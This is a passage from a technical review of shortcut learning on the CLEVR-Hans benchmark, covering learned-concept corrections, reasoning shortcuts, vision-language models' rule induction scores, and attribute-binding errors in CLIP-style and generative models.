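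NEUMANN, a reasoning system from 2024, can learn logical rules from examples. It represents facts and rules as connected points in a graph and draws conclusions by passing values between them. But it too started with background knowledge written by its designers and a perception module trained on CLEVR, so its results on CLEVR-Hans don't show what a system could learn from those images alone.

### Learning the attributes without labels

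*Neural Concept Binder* (NCB) does not need attribute labels. The system first learns to compress images into slots and to reconstruct the images from them. Each slot consists of several blocks, and the design encourages different blocks to represent different properties, such as colour and shape. A clustering algorithm groups similar blocks across many images, and each group becomes a "concept" with an arbitrary code such as C4. For each block of a new object, the system finds the closest stored example and gives the block that example's code. A person has to look at a group's examples to find out what its code means.

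The NCB researchers trained a Set Transformer on these codes for two versions of CLEVR-Hans3, one with the original two-object rules and one with single-object rules (a large gray cube, a small metal cube or a large blue sphere). On their "non-confounded" split, where the planted cues still hold in the test images, accuracy was above 95% on both versions, about as good as with Slot Attention trained on attribute labels.

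They tested the shortcut only with single-object rules, using the same gray cue in class 1. Accuracy fell from 99.22% on the confounded validation images to 79.29% on the unconfounded test images, so concepts learned without labels did not prevent the shortcut either.

The researchers then tried two corrections. Applying XIL to the classifier's explanations reduced the effect of the cue. Setting the codes for gray to zero and retraining the classifier worked better and is simpler, since the classifier cannot rely on an entry that is always zero. They demonstrated both corrections on a single trained model.

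Learned concepts can be harder to correct than labelled ones. In one explanation for the class of large gray cubes, four different codes stood for gray, and one of these also covered red. The rule "ignore gray" affects only one column in the model with labelled attributes, but with learned codes a user would have to find all the relevant ones, and removing them would also discard some information about red. The explanation also lacked a code for shape. The researchers interpreted the classifier's rule as "a large gray object", which was enough to separate the three classes.

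The same work tests imperfect feedback on Sudoku puzzles with pictures of CLEVR objects in place of the digits. A solver had to learn from labelled examples which kinds of object stood for which digit. With ten examples per digit on the harder version, it solved 38% of the puzzles using the original concepts. When GPT-4, a vision-language model from 2023, chose which concepts to delete or merge, the solver's score fell to 28%, because GPT-4's inconsistent descriptions led to the removal of useful concepts. With feedback from a simulated human, the solver reached 49%. The three runs differed widely, so these averages are rough, but the example shows how corrections from an unreliable source can do harm.

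### Right label, wrong concepts

The corrections above depend on the entry for gray representing gray. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) study failures of this kind of assumption in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Their suite, rsbench, tests systems that have a correct rule but must learn its concepts from the final labels. Such a system can learn the wrong concepts and still get the labels right, which is called a *reasoning shortcut*. For example, a driving system might mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop for both.

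One of the tasks, CLE4EVR, uses rendered scenes inspired by CLEVR and CLEVR-Hans. An image is positive if at least two of its objects have the same colour and the same shape. Suppose a model consistently mistakes blue cones for red pyramids and red pyramids for blue cones. Two blue cones still match when the model sees them as two red pyramids, and a blue cone and a red pyramid still differ when their descriptions are swapped. The model gets every label right, so training on the labels doesn't correct the mistake. The error only matters if someone reuses the concepts for another task, such as finding red objects. If some combinations of objects are missing from the training images, the model can also merge colours or shapes it should distinguish.

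Bortolotti and colleagues provide a way to count these errors before training any model. Let c be the true concepts in an image and β(c) the label that the rule assigns to them. A substitution α replaces some concepts with others. It is compatible with the training data if

β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every combination c in the training set. The intended concepts always satisfy this, so a count above 1 means that a reasoning shortcut exists. For a rule that takes the exclusive-or of three binary concepts, their program counts 24 solutions when the training set contains every combination and 192 when it contains only one example. More varied data helps, but doesn't always leave a single solution.

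They did not report model scores for CLE4EVR in their main experiments, but the problem was severe on other tasks. In one, the system DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition and had to learn to recognise handwritten digits from the sums of pairs. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for the sums and 0.06 for the digits. In another task, with patterns of coloured shapes, it scored 0.87 for the labels and 0.25 for the concepts.

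This is the reverse of the failure in CLEVR-Hans, where the object-level model of Stammer and colleagues learned the attributes from labels and then found a wrong rule for combining them. A system with a reasoning shortcut has the right rule but misidentifies the attributes. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that work on CLEVR-Hans typically supplies labels for all the attributes, which hides this misidentification. They regard such labels as the only general and certain way to prevent it, though other measures can help, such as training the model to reconstruct its images, as NCB does. If a model misidentifies colours, an instruction to ignore gray could make it ignore a different colour instead.

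### How well corrections work on other images

The XIL results on CLEVR-Hans date from 2021, and two studies from 2026 report less favourable results for correcting explanations on other image data. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the clothing. They planted three kinds of cue: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, and a tint over the whole image. The cue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test, the cue was random.

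They compared two ways to use a mask of the clothing. The first constrains the explanation, either by penalising importance outside the mask or by making the heatmap resemble the mask. The second changes the training images, for instance by adding pictures that show only the clothing, or by training the network to be less confident when the clothing is missing.

Constraining the explanations raised the share of importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy under random cues by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Both accuracy gains are somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each correction by its accuracy under random cues, which a user with only confounded images could not measure.

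When the cue was a corner square or a strongly predictive background, training on the clothing alone gave the best results, because masking removes these cues. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing. The gray cube in CLEVR-Hans3 presents the same difficulty, and correcting heatmaps failed there too. But Dembinsky and colleagues did not test corrections to individual attributes, so their results don't contradict the larger gain Stammer and colleagues obtained that way.

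*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five correction methods when data are scarce and the false cue is very strong. The methods that use explanations generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which makes small changes to an image until the model's prediction flips, then adds such edited images to the training data. In CLEVR-Hans, a useful edit would change a gray cube to red while keeping the image in class 1, which would give the model an example that the confounded split lacks. Like the better method in the study by Dembinsky and colleagues, counterfactual knowledge distillation changes the training data instead of only the explanation.

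The other four methods require knowing which images contain the false cue. Labelling them by hand is often impractical, and the study found that an automatic method, which groups images by their heatmaps, had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Researchers also can't reliably tell which settings work best when they have only a few validation images that contradict the cue. Stammer and colleagues, for example, gave the attribute penalty a weight of 1,000 on CLEVR-Hans3 and 10 on CLEVR-Hans7, and the confounded validation images could not have shown directly whether either weight removed the shortcut.

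## How well do pretrained vision-language models do on CLEVR-Hans?

The classifiers in the previous sections learned their rules from thousands of CLEVR-Hans images. In 2025, two groups of researchers tested VLMs that had no such training and had to work out each rule from example images in a prompt. Most scores were near chance. In the better-known test, however, the planted cues still predicted the correct class in the images used for scoring, so a model could not lose points by relying on them.

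### Twenty example images and a written rule

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) turned the three classes of CLEVR-Hans3 into three yes-or-no tasks. In each task, the positive images came from one class and the negatives presumably came from the other two. The model received ten positive and ten negative example images, then classified 20 query images, again ten of each. Random guessing scores 50% on average, as does always giving the same answer.

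In the first step of the test, the prompt contained all 20 example images, with the first ten identified as positive and the rest as negative. The model had to describe each image, find a rule that fits every positive example and no negative one, check the rule against the negatives, and write it down concisely. In the second step, the model received this rule with a query image and had to answer "Yes" or "No". The second prompt did not refer to the example images, so any information about them that the model left out of its rule was probably lost.

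The final score doesn't distinguish errors caused by a bad rule from errors caused by misapplying a good one. Nothing outside the model checked the rule, so a model could write one that contradicted several of the examples and still go on to answer the queries.

Wüst and colleagues used the same prompt for CLEVR-Hans and four collections of photographs, so it isn't tailored to CLEVR scenes. It mentions interactions, actions and settings, which these scenes lack, but not size or material, which the class rules depend on. This may have lowered the models' accuracy.

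### Five open models at chance

Wüst and colleagues tested five open VLMs three times each, with some randomness in word choice. They then repeated the test with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word.

| Model | Average of three runs | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| InternVL3-14B | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 50.0% | 50.0% |
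| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | 50.0% | 50.0% |

(The description of the set-up names a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, but the results refer to the version with 7 billion.)

Each run involves 60 query decisions, 20 for each task. For a model that guesses, the standard error of the score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

Averaging three runs reduces this to 3.7 points at best, or probably somewhat more if the runs use the same images. None of the five models clearly differs from chance.

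Two of the five models, Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, scored exactly 50.0% in both columns. Random guessing would get exactly half of 60 answers right about one time in ten, and exactly half of 180 right about one time in 17. The two models more likely gave the same answer to every query image in a task, which always gets ten out of 20 right. A very broad rule, such as "the scene contains objects of several colours", would have this effect because it fits almost every image.

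Wüst and colleagues don't report how often each model answered "Yes", so this explanation is a guess. They do give an example of it on photographs, where the task was to tell round objects from other objects. Qwen3-VL proposed a rule about items associated with "abundance or surplus", then classified both query images as positive.

These models could do better than chance in this test format. On COCOLogic, a set of photographs with rules such as "a dog or a car, but not both", they scored between 71.5% and 78.4% with the same prompts and the same number of examples. On Bongard-RWR, another of the collections, where photographs illustrate abstract ideas such as "triangular objects", they scored near chance, between 46.4% and 55.8%. The models could also extract useful information from the CLEVR-Hans3 images, since all five scored between 66% and 86% when a program search chose the rule.

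### Reasoning models

Wüst and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They ran each model once.

| Model | Right answers out of 60 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 18 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking | 28 | 46.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 65.0% |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the only one of the eight models that scored above chance. A model that guessed on every image would match or beat GPT-5's 39 correct answers in about 1.4% of runs. If the 60 decisions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy would be roughly 52% to 76%.

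But the decisions are not independent, because the model writes one rule for each task and applies it to all 20 query images. A run therefore tests only three rules. If GPT-5 found one of them, applied it perfectly, and did no better than chance on the other two tasks, it would get about 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 right answers, one more than it actually got. It might instead have found a partly correct rule for every task. Wüst and colleagues don't break the score down by task, and one lucky or unlucky rule can move the total by more than 16 points.

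It's also unclear how much the long reasoning contributed, because Wüst and colleagues did not prompt GPT-5 directly with its reasoning turned off. Reasoning did not help the other two models. Qwen3-VL scored 50.0% without it and 46.7% with it, and Kimi-VL fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. Reasoning was also slow. The supplement to *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2026), the conference version of the same work, lists 3,208 seconds (about 53 minutes) for GPT-5 on CLEVR-Hans3 and more than twice that for Qwen3-VL.

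Kimi-VL's 30.0% is harder to explain than a score near 50%. Random guessing would score this low only about once in 750 runs. The model may have written a rule that described the negative images, or it may often have failed to finish its reasoning, with missing answers counted as wrong. Wüst and colleagues warn that long reasoning can end in repetitive loops. In a related experiment, Qwen3-VL gave no final response in over 60% of cases when it received written descriptions instead of images. They don't explain how they scored unfinished answers in the main comparison.

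Kimi-VL's reasoning version also did badly on COCOLogic, scoring 52.2% compared with the ordinary version's 77.9%. So its low score on CLEVR-Hans3 probably has more to do with the model's reasoning than with the rendered scenes.

### The planted cues were part of the right answer

CLEVR-Hans is known as a test of shortcut learning, but Wüst and colleagues say in their supplement that they took the query images from the confounded validation set, "turning the originally confounded classification task into a standard one". A VLM's score of 50% therefore can't be explained by the model relying on the gray cube.

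In line with this choice, they state the class 2 rule as "small metal cube and small metal sphere", although the sphere's metal finish is a planted cue in the original dataset. A model that requires the sphere to be metal is therefore correct in their version of the task.

The same applies to the gray cubes of class 1, where a model could have scored very well by using nothing except the planted cue. Suppose that it answers "Yes" whenever a scene contains a large gray cube. Every positive query image contains one. A random CLEVR object is a large gray cube with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/48, and a negative scene has at most eight objects besides the two that its own class requires. If the program that generates the scenes picks those other objects at random, the probability that a negative scene contains a large gray cube is at most

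1 − (47/48)⁸ ≈ 15.5%.

The model would accept all of the positives and reject at least about 84.5% of the negatives, for an expected score of at least 92%. A model that scores 50% on this task has failed either to find the planted cue or to apply it.

The ordinary network that Stammer and colleagues trained did very well on this split and lost accuracy only when the cues stopped holding. The VLMs did not reach comparable accuracy even while the cues held. Wüst and colleagues also discuss shortcuts on CLEVR-Hans3, but they mean accidental patterns among the 20 examples, such as the presence of red objects, rather than the cues that the dataset's makers planted.

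The confounded split was a reasonable choice for testing whether a program search helps VLMs infer rules. The ten positive examples of class 1 fit both "a large cube and a large cylinder" and "a large gray cube and a large cylinder", so they aren't enough to work out the correct label of an unconfounded query image, such as one with a large red cube and a large cylinder.

Such query images would still help show which of the two rules a model prefers when both fit. Researchers could keep the examples fixed and score the same written rule on query images from both splits. A model that writes "large gray cube" should do well on one set and badly on the other. The test only works if the model does well on the confounded images, and five open models and two of the three reasoning models did not.

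### A test that used both splits

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, tested a vision-language model on both the confounded validation images and the unconfounded test images. They call the model Qwen-7B and cite a 2023 report on a language model of that name. They must have used a version that accepts images, but they don't specify which.

Their procedure differs from the one with 20 examples. They sampled 300 training images from each class and divided them into 60 groups of five. The VLM proposed a rule for each group, and the most common rule became the rule for the class. The VLM then classified each new image by comparing it with all three rules and choosing one of the three classes.

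Chance is therefore 33.3%, so the main scores of a little above 50% are above chance, though they would look like guessing in a yes-or-no task.

| Prompting of Qwen-7B | Confounded validation images | Unconfounded test images | Gap (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 54.76% | 51.60% | 3.2 | 15% |
| Step by step | 34.44% | 35.85% | −1.4 | not meaningful |

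With direct prompting, the model was 21 points above chance on the validation images and 18 points above on the test images. So its rules contained some useful information, unlike those of most of the models that Wüst and colleagues tested. This doesn't mean that the older model was better at finding rules, because it had 300 images per class to work with and a vote to filter out unusual proposals.

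An incomplete rule is also less of a problem when choosing among three classes than when answering "Yes" or "No", because it only has to fit its own class better than the other two rules do. For example, a class 3 rule that mentions only a blue sphere would pick out most class 3 images, which would help even if the other two rules were useless.

With step-by-step prompting, the model's performance fell to chance. For each image, the model listed the kinds of attribute and relationship to look for, identified the objects' attributes, and then identified the relationships between the objects. After doing this for every image, it inferred a rule.

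Peng and colleagues blame the low score on long, redundant rules that overwhelmed the model when it tried to apply them. Their error count supports this. On tasks with one true rule, 99.6% of the rules the VLM proposed contained something redundant, and 98% left out something necessary. But the count comes from an analysis of their full method, which adds a logic program to the same stages, rather than of the step-by-step baseline.

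The same kind of prompting worked better on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about transforming grids of numbers, where it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 5.25% to 9.25% and also improved two other models. Those models were larger than Qwen-7B and received the puzzles as text, so they did not have to recognise objects in a picture. On CLEVR-Hans, more steps gave a small model more chances to misdescribe a scene and carry the mistake into its rule.

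### What a gap of three points can show

The VLM's direct score fell by 3.2 points when the planted cues no longer held, compared with 29.2 points for the ordinary network of Stammer and colleagues. The VLM lost 15% of its above-chance accuracy, and the network lost 44%. This is weak evidence that the VLM relied less on the cues, perhaps because it had learned about cubes of every colour in pretraining.

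The 3.2-point gap might be noise. Peng and colleagues don't report how many images they used for these scores, or any repeated runs. If they used all 2,250 images in each split, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points, so the gap is just over two standard errors. If they used 300 images from each split, the standard error is about 4 points, which is larger than the gap. Neither estimate accounts for variation in the rules. Another sample of training images could have produced a different winning rule for class 1, with or without the word "gray", and changed every answer that depended on it.

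If the gap is real, its size depends on which classes the model could recognise, and Peng and colleagues report only the average across classes. Class 3, which is defined by blue and yellow spheres, has no planted cue. If most of the model's accuracy came from recognising those spheres, the average would barely change between the splits, whatever rule the model used for class 1.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that the model accepts an image as class 1 only if the large cube is gray, and that nothing else changes between the splits. About one in eight class 1 test images has a gray cube, so the model loses seven eighths of its accuracy on that class. If it recognised all three classes equally well on the validation images, at about 55% each, the average would fall by

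(7/8 × 54.76) / 3 ≈ 16 points.

This is five times the gap that Peng and colleagues found, so a model that was equally accurate on all three classes could not have relied entirely on gray. But a model that recognised only 11% of class 1 images on the validation set would lose just 3.2 points in the same way. It would need about 77% accuracy on the other two classes to reach the measured average, which is possible. The result is therefore compatible with total reliance on the gray cue, or with none if the gap is noise.

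Careless application of the rules could also hide a shortcut. Every class 1 image in the training set has a large gray cube, so "gray" probably appeared in many of the proposed rules. Peng and colleagues observed that the VLM did not strictly follow its rules when classifying images, although they were describing their full method. If a model's rule requires a gray cube but the model accepts a red one, it gets the test image right by mistake. Its score would be the same if it had correctly treated colour as irrelevant. Reading the three winning rules would be a simpler way to check for the shortcut, but Peng and colleagues don't list them.

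With step-by-step prompting, both scores are within 3 points of chance, so the small reversed gap between them is not evidence of robustness. OC-NAL's scores on the six classes of CLEVR-Hans7 were also within 3 points of chance.

### Newer models

The scores above are for models from 2025 or earlier. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2026) reported the same CLEVR-Hans3 scores at a computer-vision conference and added no newer models. There appears to be no published result for a 2026 model on either split.

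Research on inferring rules from example images has continued with other images. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) trains a VLM to state the rule behind its examples and tests it on eight sets of tasks from two other collections, including two sets based on CLEVR. *RuleForge* (2026) describes a VLM that learns from sheets of positive and negative images to explain the rule, check a proposed rule, or list facts about the scene. The model also learns to write programs that build new scenes from a given rule, where properties outside the rule can vary.

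Much stronger general-purpose VLMs have also appeared since GPT-5, so its score of 65.0% is a poor guide to how well current models would do on these tasks.

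## What goes wrong when a scene contains many objects?

A CLEVR-Hans scene contains up to ten objects, and each class rule depends on the properties of at least two of them. A model can detect every colour, shape and size in the picture and still get the class wrong if it assigns them to the wrong objects. CLIP-style models, which reduce a whole picture to a single vector, are especially prone to these binding errors. VLMs that write answers also make them, and even a modest error rate can prevent a model from finding the right rule from 20 example images.

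### The same attributes in different pairings

Class 3 of CLEVR-Hans3 requires a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere. Compare two scenes:

- Scene A has a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere.
- Scene B has a small blue sphere and a large yellow sphere.

Only scene A belongs to class 3. But if we list the attributes in each scene without saying which object has them, both lists read: large, small, blue, yellow, sphere, sphere. Suppose that an image encoder, the network that turns a picture into a vector, has one vector for each attribute and adds them up:

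A = (large + blue + sphere) + (small + yellow + sphere)

B = (small + blue + sphere) + (large + yellow + sphere)

The two sums are equal. CLIP scores a caption by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the image's vector, so any caption, even an exact description of scene A, would get the same score for both scenes. Researchers say such a model treats the scene as a "bag" of concepts.

The same thing can happen in class 1, which requires a large cube and a large cylinder. A scene with those two objects and a small sphere has the same bag as one with a large cube, a small cylinder and a large sphere.

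Crowded scenes make the problem worse because the right attributes are more likely to appear on the wrong objects. Suppose a program picks each object's attributes at random, and a model accepts a scene as class 3 if it contains something blue, something yellow, at least two spheres and both sizes. The model would accept 1.6% of scenes with three objects and 47% of scenes with ten, although only about 3% of the ten-object scenes would satisfy the actual rule.

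### Can one vector keep the pairings apart?

A real encoder is more complicated than a sum of attributes, but *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a perfect encoder would produce something like this sum. The paper sets four requirements for an ideal system of vectors. The first is basic recognition, which means that an image must match the names of its objects better than other names, and that changing an object's attribute must matter less than replacing the object. The other three are attribute binding, spatial relations and negation.

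According to the paper's abstract, no CLIP-like system can meet any two of these requirements at once, but the proofs only show that the first requirement is incompatible with each of the others.

The proof about binding starts with an image of two objects, x₁ and x₂. Let i(x) be the vector for an image of object x, and t(a) the vector for the name of attribute a, all with length 1. The vector u for the two-object image should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from those of all other objects. Kang and colleagues therefore choose the u that maximises

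u · i(x₁) + u · i(x₂) − Σ u · i(xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other objects. If the vectors of all the objects add up to about zero, the best u points in the direction of i(x₁) + i(x₂).

Next come the attributes. A red car should still look like a car to the model, so its vector is mostly that of a car, with a small shift towards "red":

i(x with a) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a).

Here δ is small, and p depends only on δ and on how closely the attribute is related to the object. If "red" is as closely related to balls as to cars, p is the same for both. An image of x with attribute a and y with attribute b then has a vector in the direction of

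(1 − δ)(i(x) + i(y)) + p t(a) + q t(b),

where q does for b what p does for a. Swapping the attributes between the objects doesn't change this expression, so the two images get the same vector.

The assumption that attributes are equally related to all objects suits CLEVR, where the program chooses colour, size and shape independently. The argument is weaker where Kang and colleagues say that the objects' vectors add up to about zero because random vectors in many dimensions are spread symmetrically. The sum of M random vectors of length 1 typically has length √M, so a sum near zero requires a more balanced arrangement than chance provides.

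The proof also puts each image's vector in the best possible position, but the first requirement is only that right names score higher than wrong ones. A vector slightly away from that position could still meet the requirement, so an encoder could add a small component for each pairing and keep the two images apart.

When Kang and colleagues added random noise in a simulation, the vectors for the two pairings still had a cosine similarity of about 1. This doesn't rule out that an encoder could learn a component that distinguishes the pairings. The argument gives a good reason to expect one-vector models to lose pairings, but it doesn't prove that they must.

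A similar proof concerns spatial relations, which some CLEVR-Hans7 rules use. Suppose an image shares its objects' locations with a second image and their left-right relation with a third. It should be closer to both than to an unrelated image. Kang and colleagues prove that any extra similarity to one comes with an equal loss of similarity to the other.

Existing models do badly at binding. On CLEVR-bind, which uses CLEVR-style scenes to isolate this ability, six CLIP-style models scored between 11% and 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

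Kang and colleagues got better results without retraining CLIP. CLIP's image network divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each, but the usual score uses only one summary vector. Kang and colleagues instead compared every patch with every word of the caption and trained a small network on the resulting grid of similarities. This raised accuracy on CLEVR-bind from 20% to 40%, so the patch vectors contain some information about pairings that the usual score doesn't capture.

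### Small objects and late mentions

If the vector for an image is a sum over its objects, each object should also become harder to detect as more are added. For k objects whose vectors are at right angles, the cosine between the image and each object is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.32 for ten. Kang and colleagues found a similar decline in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When a photograph contained more than six to eight objects, their names matched it about as poorly as they matched random noise.

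The decline affects some objects much more than others. *Analyzing CLIP’s Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025) introduces two collections of rendered images with two to five objects each. SimCO has 17 simple shapes and about 85,000 images. ComCO has 72 everyday objects, such as chairs and bicycles, and about 190,000 images. To test the effect of size, the researchers used scenes in which one object was much larger than the others and varied its position. They then trained a simple classifier to identify each object from the image vector alone. These are the results on ComCO for one of OpenAI's CLIP models, ViT-L/14:

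| Objects in the image | Accuracy on the largest object | Accuracy on the smaller objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 33–34% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 19–22% |
| 5 | 100% | 15–20% |

The classifier almost always identified the largest object, but its accuracy on the smaller ones fell by more than half when the number of objects rose from two to five. On SimCO, which looks more like CLEVR, accuracy on the smaller objects fell from 40–50% with three objects to 32–42% with five. The SimCO results for two objects don't fit the pattern, since the classifier identified even the larger object only 64% of the time. But that part of the test probably used only 42 images, because all its percentages are multiples of 1/42.

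The text encoder has a similar bias towards the first object in a caption. In another test on ComCO, CLIP had to choose between a caption that listed all the objects in an image and one that replaced the last object with something else. Both captions began with the largest object. OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 80% of the time. When the researchers moved the largest object to the end of the correct caption, its accuracy fell to 61%. A CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, fell from 83% to 51%, about the level of guessing. SigLIP, a related model with a different training objective, fell less, from 85% to 74%.

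Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, looked for the source of both biases. A large object covers more patches, and they found that the summary vector draws more on large objects than on small ones. The text bias may come from the training captions. In a sample of 200,000 LAION images, captions usually mentioned the largest object early, so learning to match text to images could lead a text encoder to give early words more weight. In line with this, the text bias grew during training, and two text encoders trained without images did not have it.

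The size bias was weaker in photographs. Abbasi and colleagues took images with four objects and searched for the most similar image of a single object. With ComCO images, the match showed the largest object in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. With COCO photographs, the range was 37% to 44%, where 25% would be expected if size made no difference.

Neither study tested the CLEVR-Hans rules. If the size bias carries over, a CLIP-style classifier should have particular trouble with class 2, whose rule concerns a small sphere and a small cube. This would differ from a binding problem, because a model can't pair attributes correctly for an object it has barely represented.

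### The colour of the other object

An earlier paper, *When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022), tested binding more directly. It put pictures of two fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options. CLIP was right 93% of the time when the picture contained a single object, but 1% of the time when it contained two. In 93% of the two-object cases it chose the colour of the other object, such as purple for a lemon next to an eggplant.

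They think CLIP scores a caption higher when it accounts for more of the picture. The word "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "yellow" contributes nothing new, while adding "purple" also accounts for the eggplant. They call this *concept association bias*.

To test the explanation, they repeated the experiment with fruits and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon. CLIP chose the right colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time. It still couldn't match colours to objects, but the objects' typical colours no longer biased it towards the wrong answer. This result is a better guide to CLEVR than the first, because shapes in CLEVR have no typical colour.

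The bias was much weaker in some models that generate text. OFA, which was trained only to generate text, was right 86% of the time with two objects in natural colours. BLIP-2 with a FlanT5 language model, which was also trained to match images with captions, was right 60% of the time.

Yamada and colleagues also added a network to CLIP that processes image and text together, and trained it to answer questions about photographs. This reduced the bias with natural colours, but with unnatural colours accuracy fell from 44% to 22%, and the model usually chose a colour that neither object had. It had apparently learned each fruit's usual colour, which is another shortcut.

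### Models that write answers

The VLMs in the CLEVR-Hans tests generate their answers as text. Such models usually give their language model many image tokens, which are separate vectors for different parts of the picture, so the proof by Kang and colleagues and the results about CLIP's summary vector don't apply to them. The tokens can represent two objects separately because they come from different places in the picture. But the model still has to combine the tokens that belong to one object without mixing in features of another.

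Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that VLMs bind features to objects using internal indices for positions in the image, regardless of what is there. They traced binding errors to failures of these indices.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, measured how such errors depend on the contents of a scene. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly on rendered scenes similar to CLEVR. In one task, the models had to say whether a scene contained a red sphere. When all the other objects were green spheres, the models were always right, even with 50 of them. When the others were a mix of green spheres and red cubes, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop, since it had no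 effect when the others were all green spheres.

In a second task, the models had to list every object in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", groups of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in the scenes with the most triplets.

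A similar mistake could change the apparent class of a CLEVR-Hans scene. Suppose a scene contains a large cube, a small cylinder, a small sphere and a large sphere. If the model mixes up the attributes of the last three, it may report a large cylinder, and the scene then appears to belong to class 1. CLEVR scenes offer many opportunities for this because they use only two sizes and two materials, so any three objects include two of the same size and two of the same material. The number of ways to choose three objects also rises from 1 in a scene of three to 120 in a scene of ten.

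Counting was harder in crowded scenes too. The models did very well with up to five objects and much worse with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical.

An accuracy of 90% is far above chance, so binding errors of this size would not by themselves bring a model down to the 50% that most VLMs scored on CLEVR-Hans3. But they could still hide the right rule. In the test by Wüst and colleagues, a model had to find a rule that fits 20 example images. If it judges each image correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it judges all 20 correctly with probability

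0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

In the other 88% of cases, the right rule would seem to contradict at least one example, so a model that follows its instructions and looks for a rule that fits every example would reject the right one.

### Looking at one object at a time

People also make binding errors when they have to judge a crowded scene at a glance, and they avoid them by attending to one object at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same approach helps VLMs. Its main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that scored at chance on CLEVR-Hans3.

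In a first test with single coloured letters, the model produced similar vectors for a red T and a red L, and for a red T and a green T. This suggests that it builds an object's representation from reusable parts for colour and shape. Reusing parts helps it deal with new combinations, but also makes objects that share a feature easier to confuse. When the model searched for a particular letter in a particular colour, its attention went mostly to wrong objects that shared one of those features.

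Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two versions of the model to search scenes of 50 letters. One version answered immediately. The other first wrote an object-level description, listing the coordinates, shape and colour of one object after another. Both were almost perfect on scenes with one target, like those in training. More targets should make the task easier, but only the version that listed the objects still did well. The one that answered immediately had probably learned some regularity of the training scenes instead of how to search.

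The results for counting were even clearer. Both versions were trained on scenes with up to ten objects and tested on scenes with 11 to 15. The version that answered immediately fell to 0% accuracy on the larger counts, while the other still did well. Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed similar trends.

They also examined attention in Molmo-7B, an open model whose developers had trained it to point at objects. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, it attended to the corresponding object. When the researchers replaced its attention to one object with its attention to another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The model therefore does search the image as it writes the list.

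This method needs training examples with the correct coordinates and attributes, which are easy to generate for rendered scenes but not for most other tasks. On real photographs, both versions had trouble even when the number of objects was one they had seen in training. Haputhanthri and colleagues did not test whether better binding helps a model infer a rule.

### Do newer models bind better?

Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) says that modern VLMs still get noticeably worse at identifying objects when scenes are cluttered or objects share features, but the studies it cites for this date from 2023 to 2025.

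There are reasons to expect fewer binding errors. The pointing experiments suggest that even small models can largely avoid them after suitable training. A reasoning model could also list the objects in a scene before answering, without special training. Listing objects might have helped GPT-5, the only model that scored above chance in the test by Wüst and colleagues, but that test did not measure binding. GPT-5 may instead have inferred better rules from equally good descriptions.

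### Errors on CLEVR-Hans scenes

The most direct evidence from CLEVR-Hans comes from Peng and colleagues, who checked facts such as "the cube is large" that their VLM extracted from the images. They counted how often facts were missing, redundant or wrong, and grouped the results by the number of true facts in the task:

| True facts | Missing | Redundant | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.3% | 86.0% | 28.0% |
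| 4 | 55.0% | 80.7% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 40.6% | 69.2% | 24.0% |

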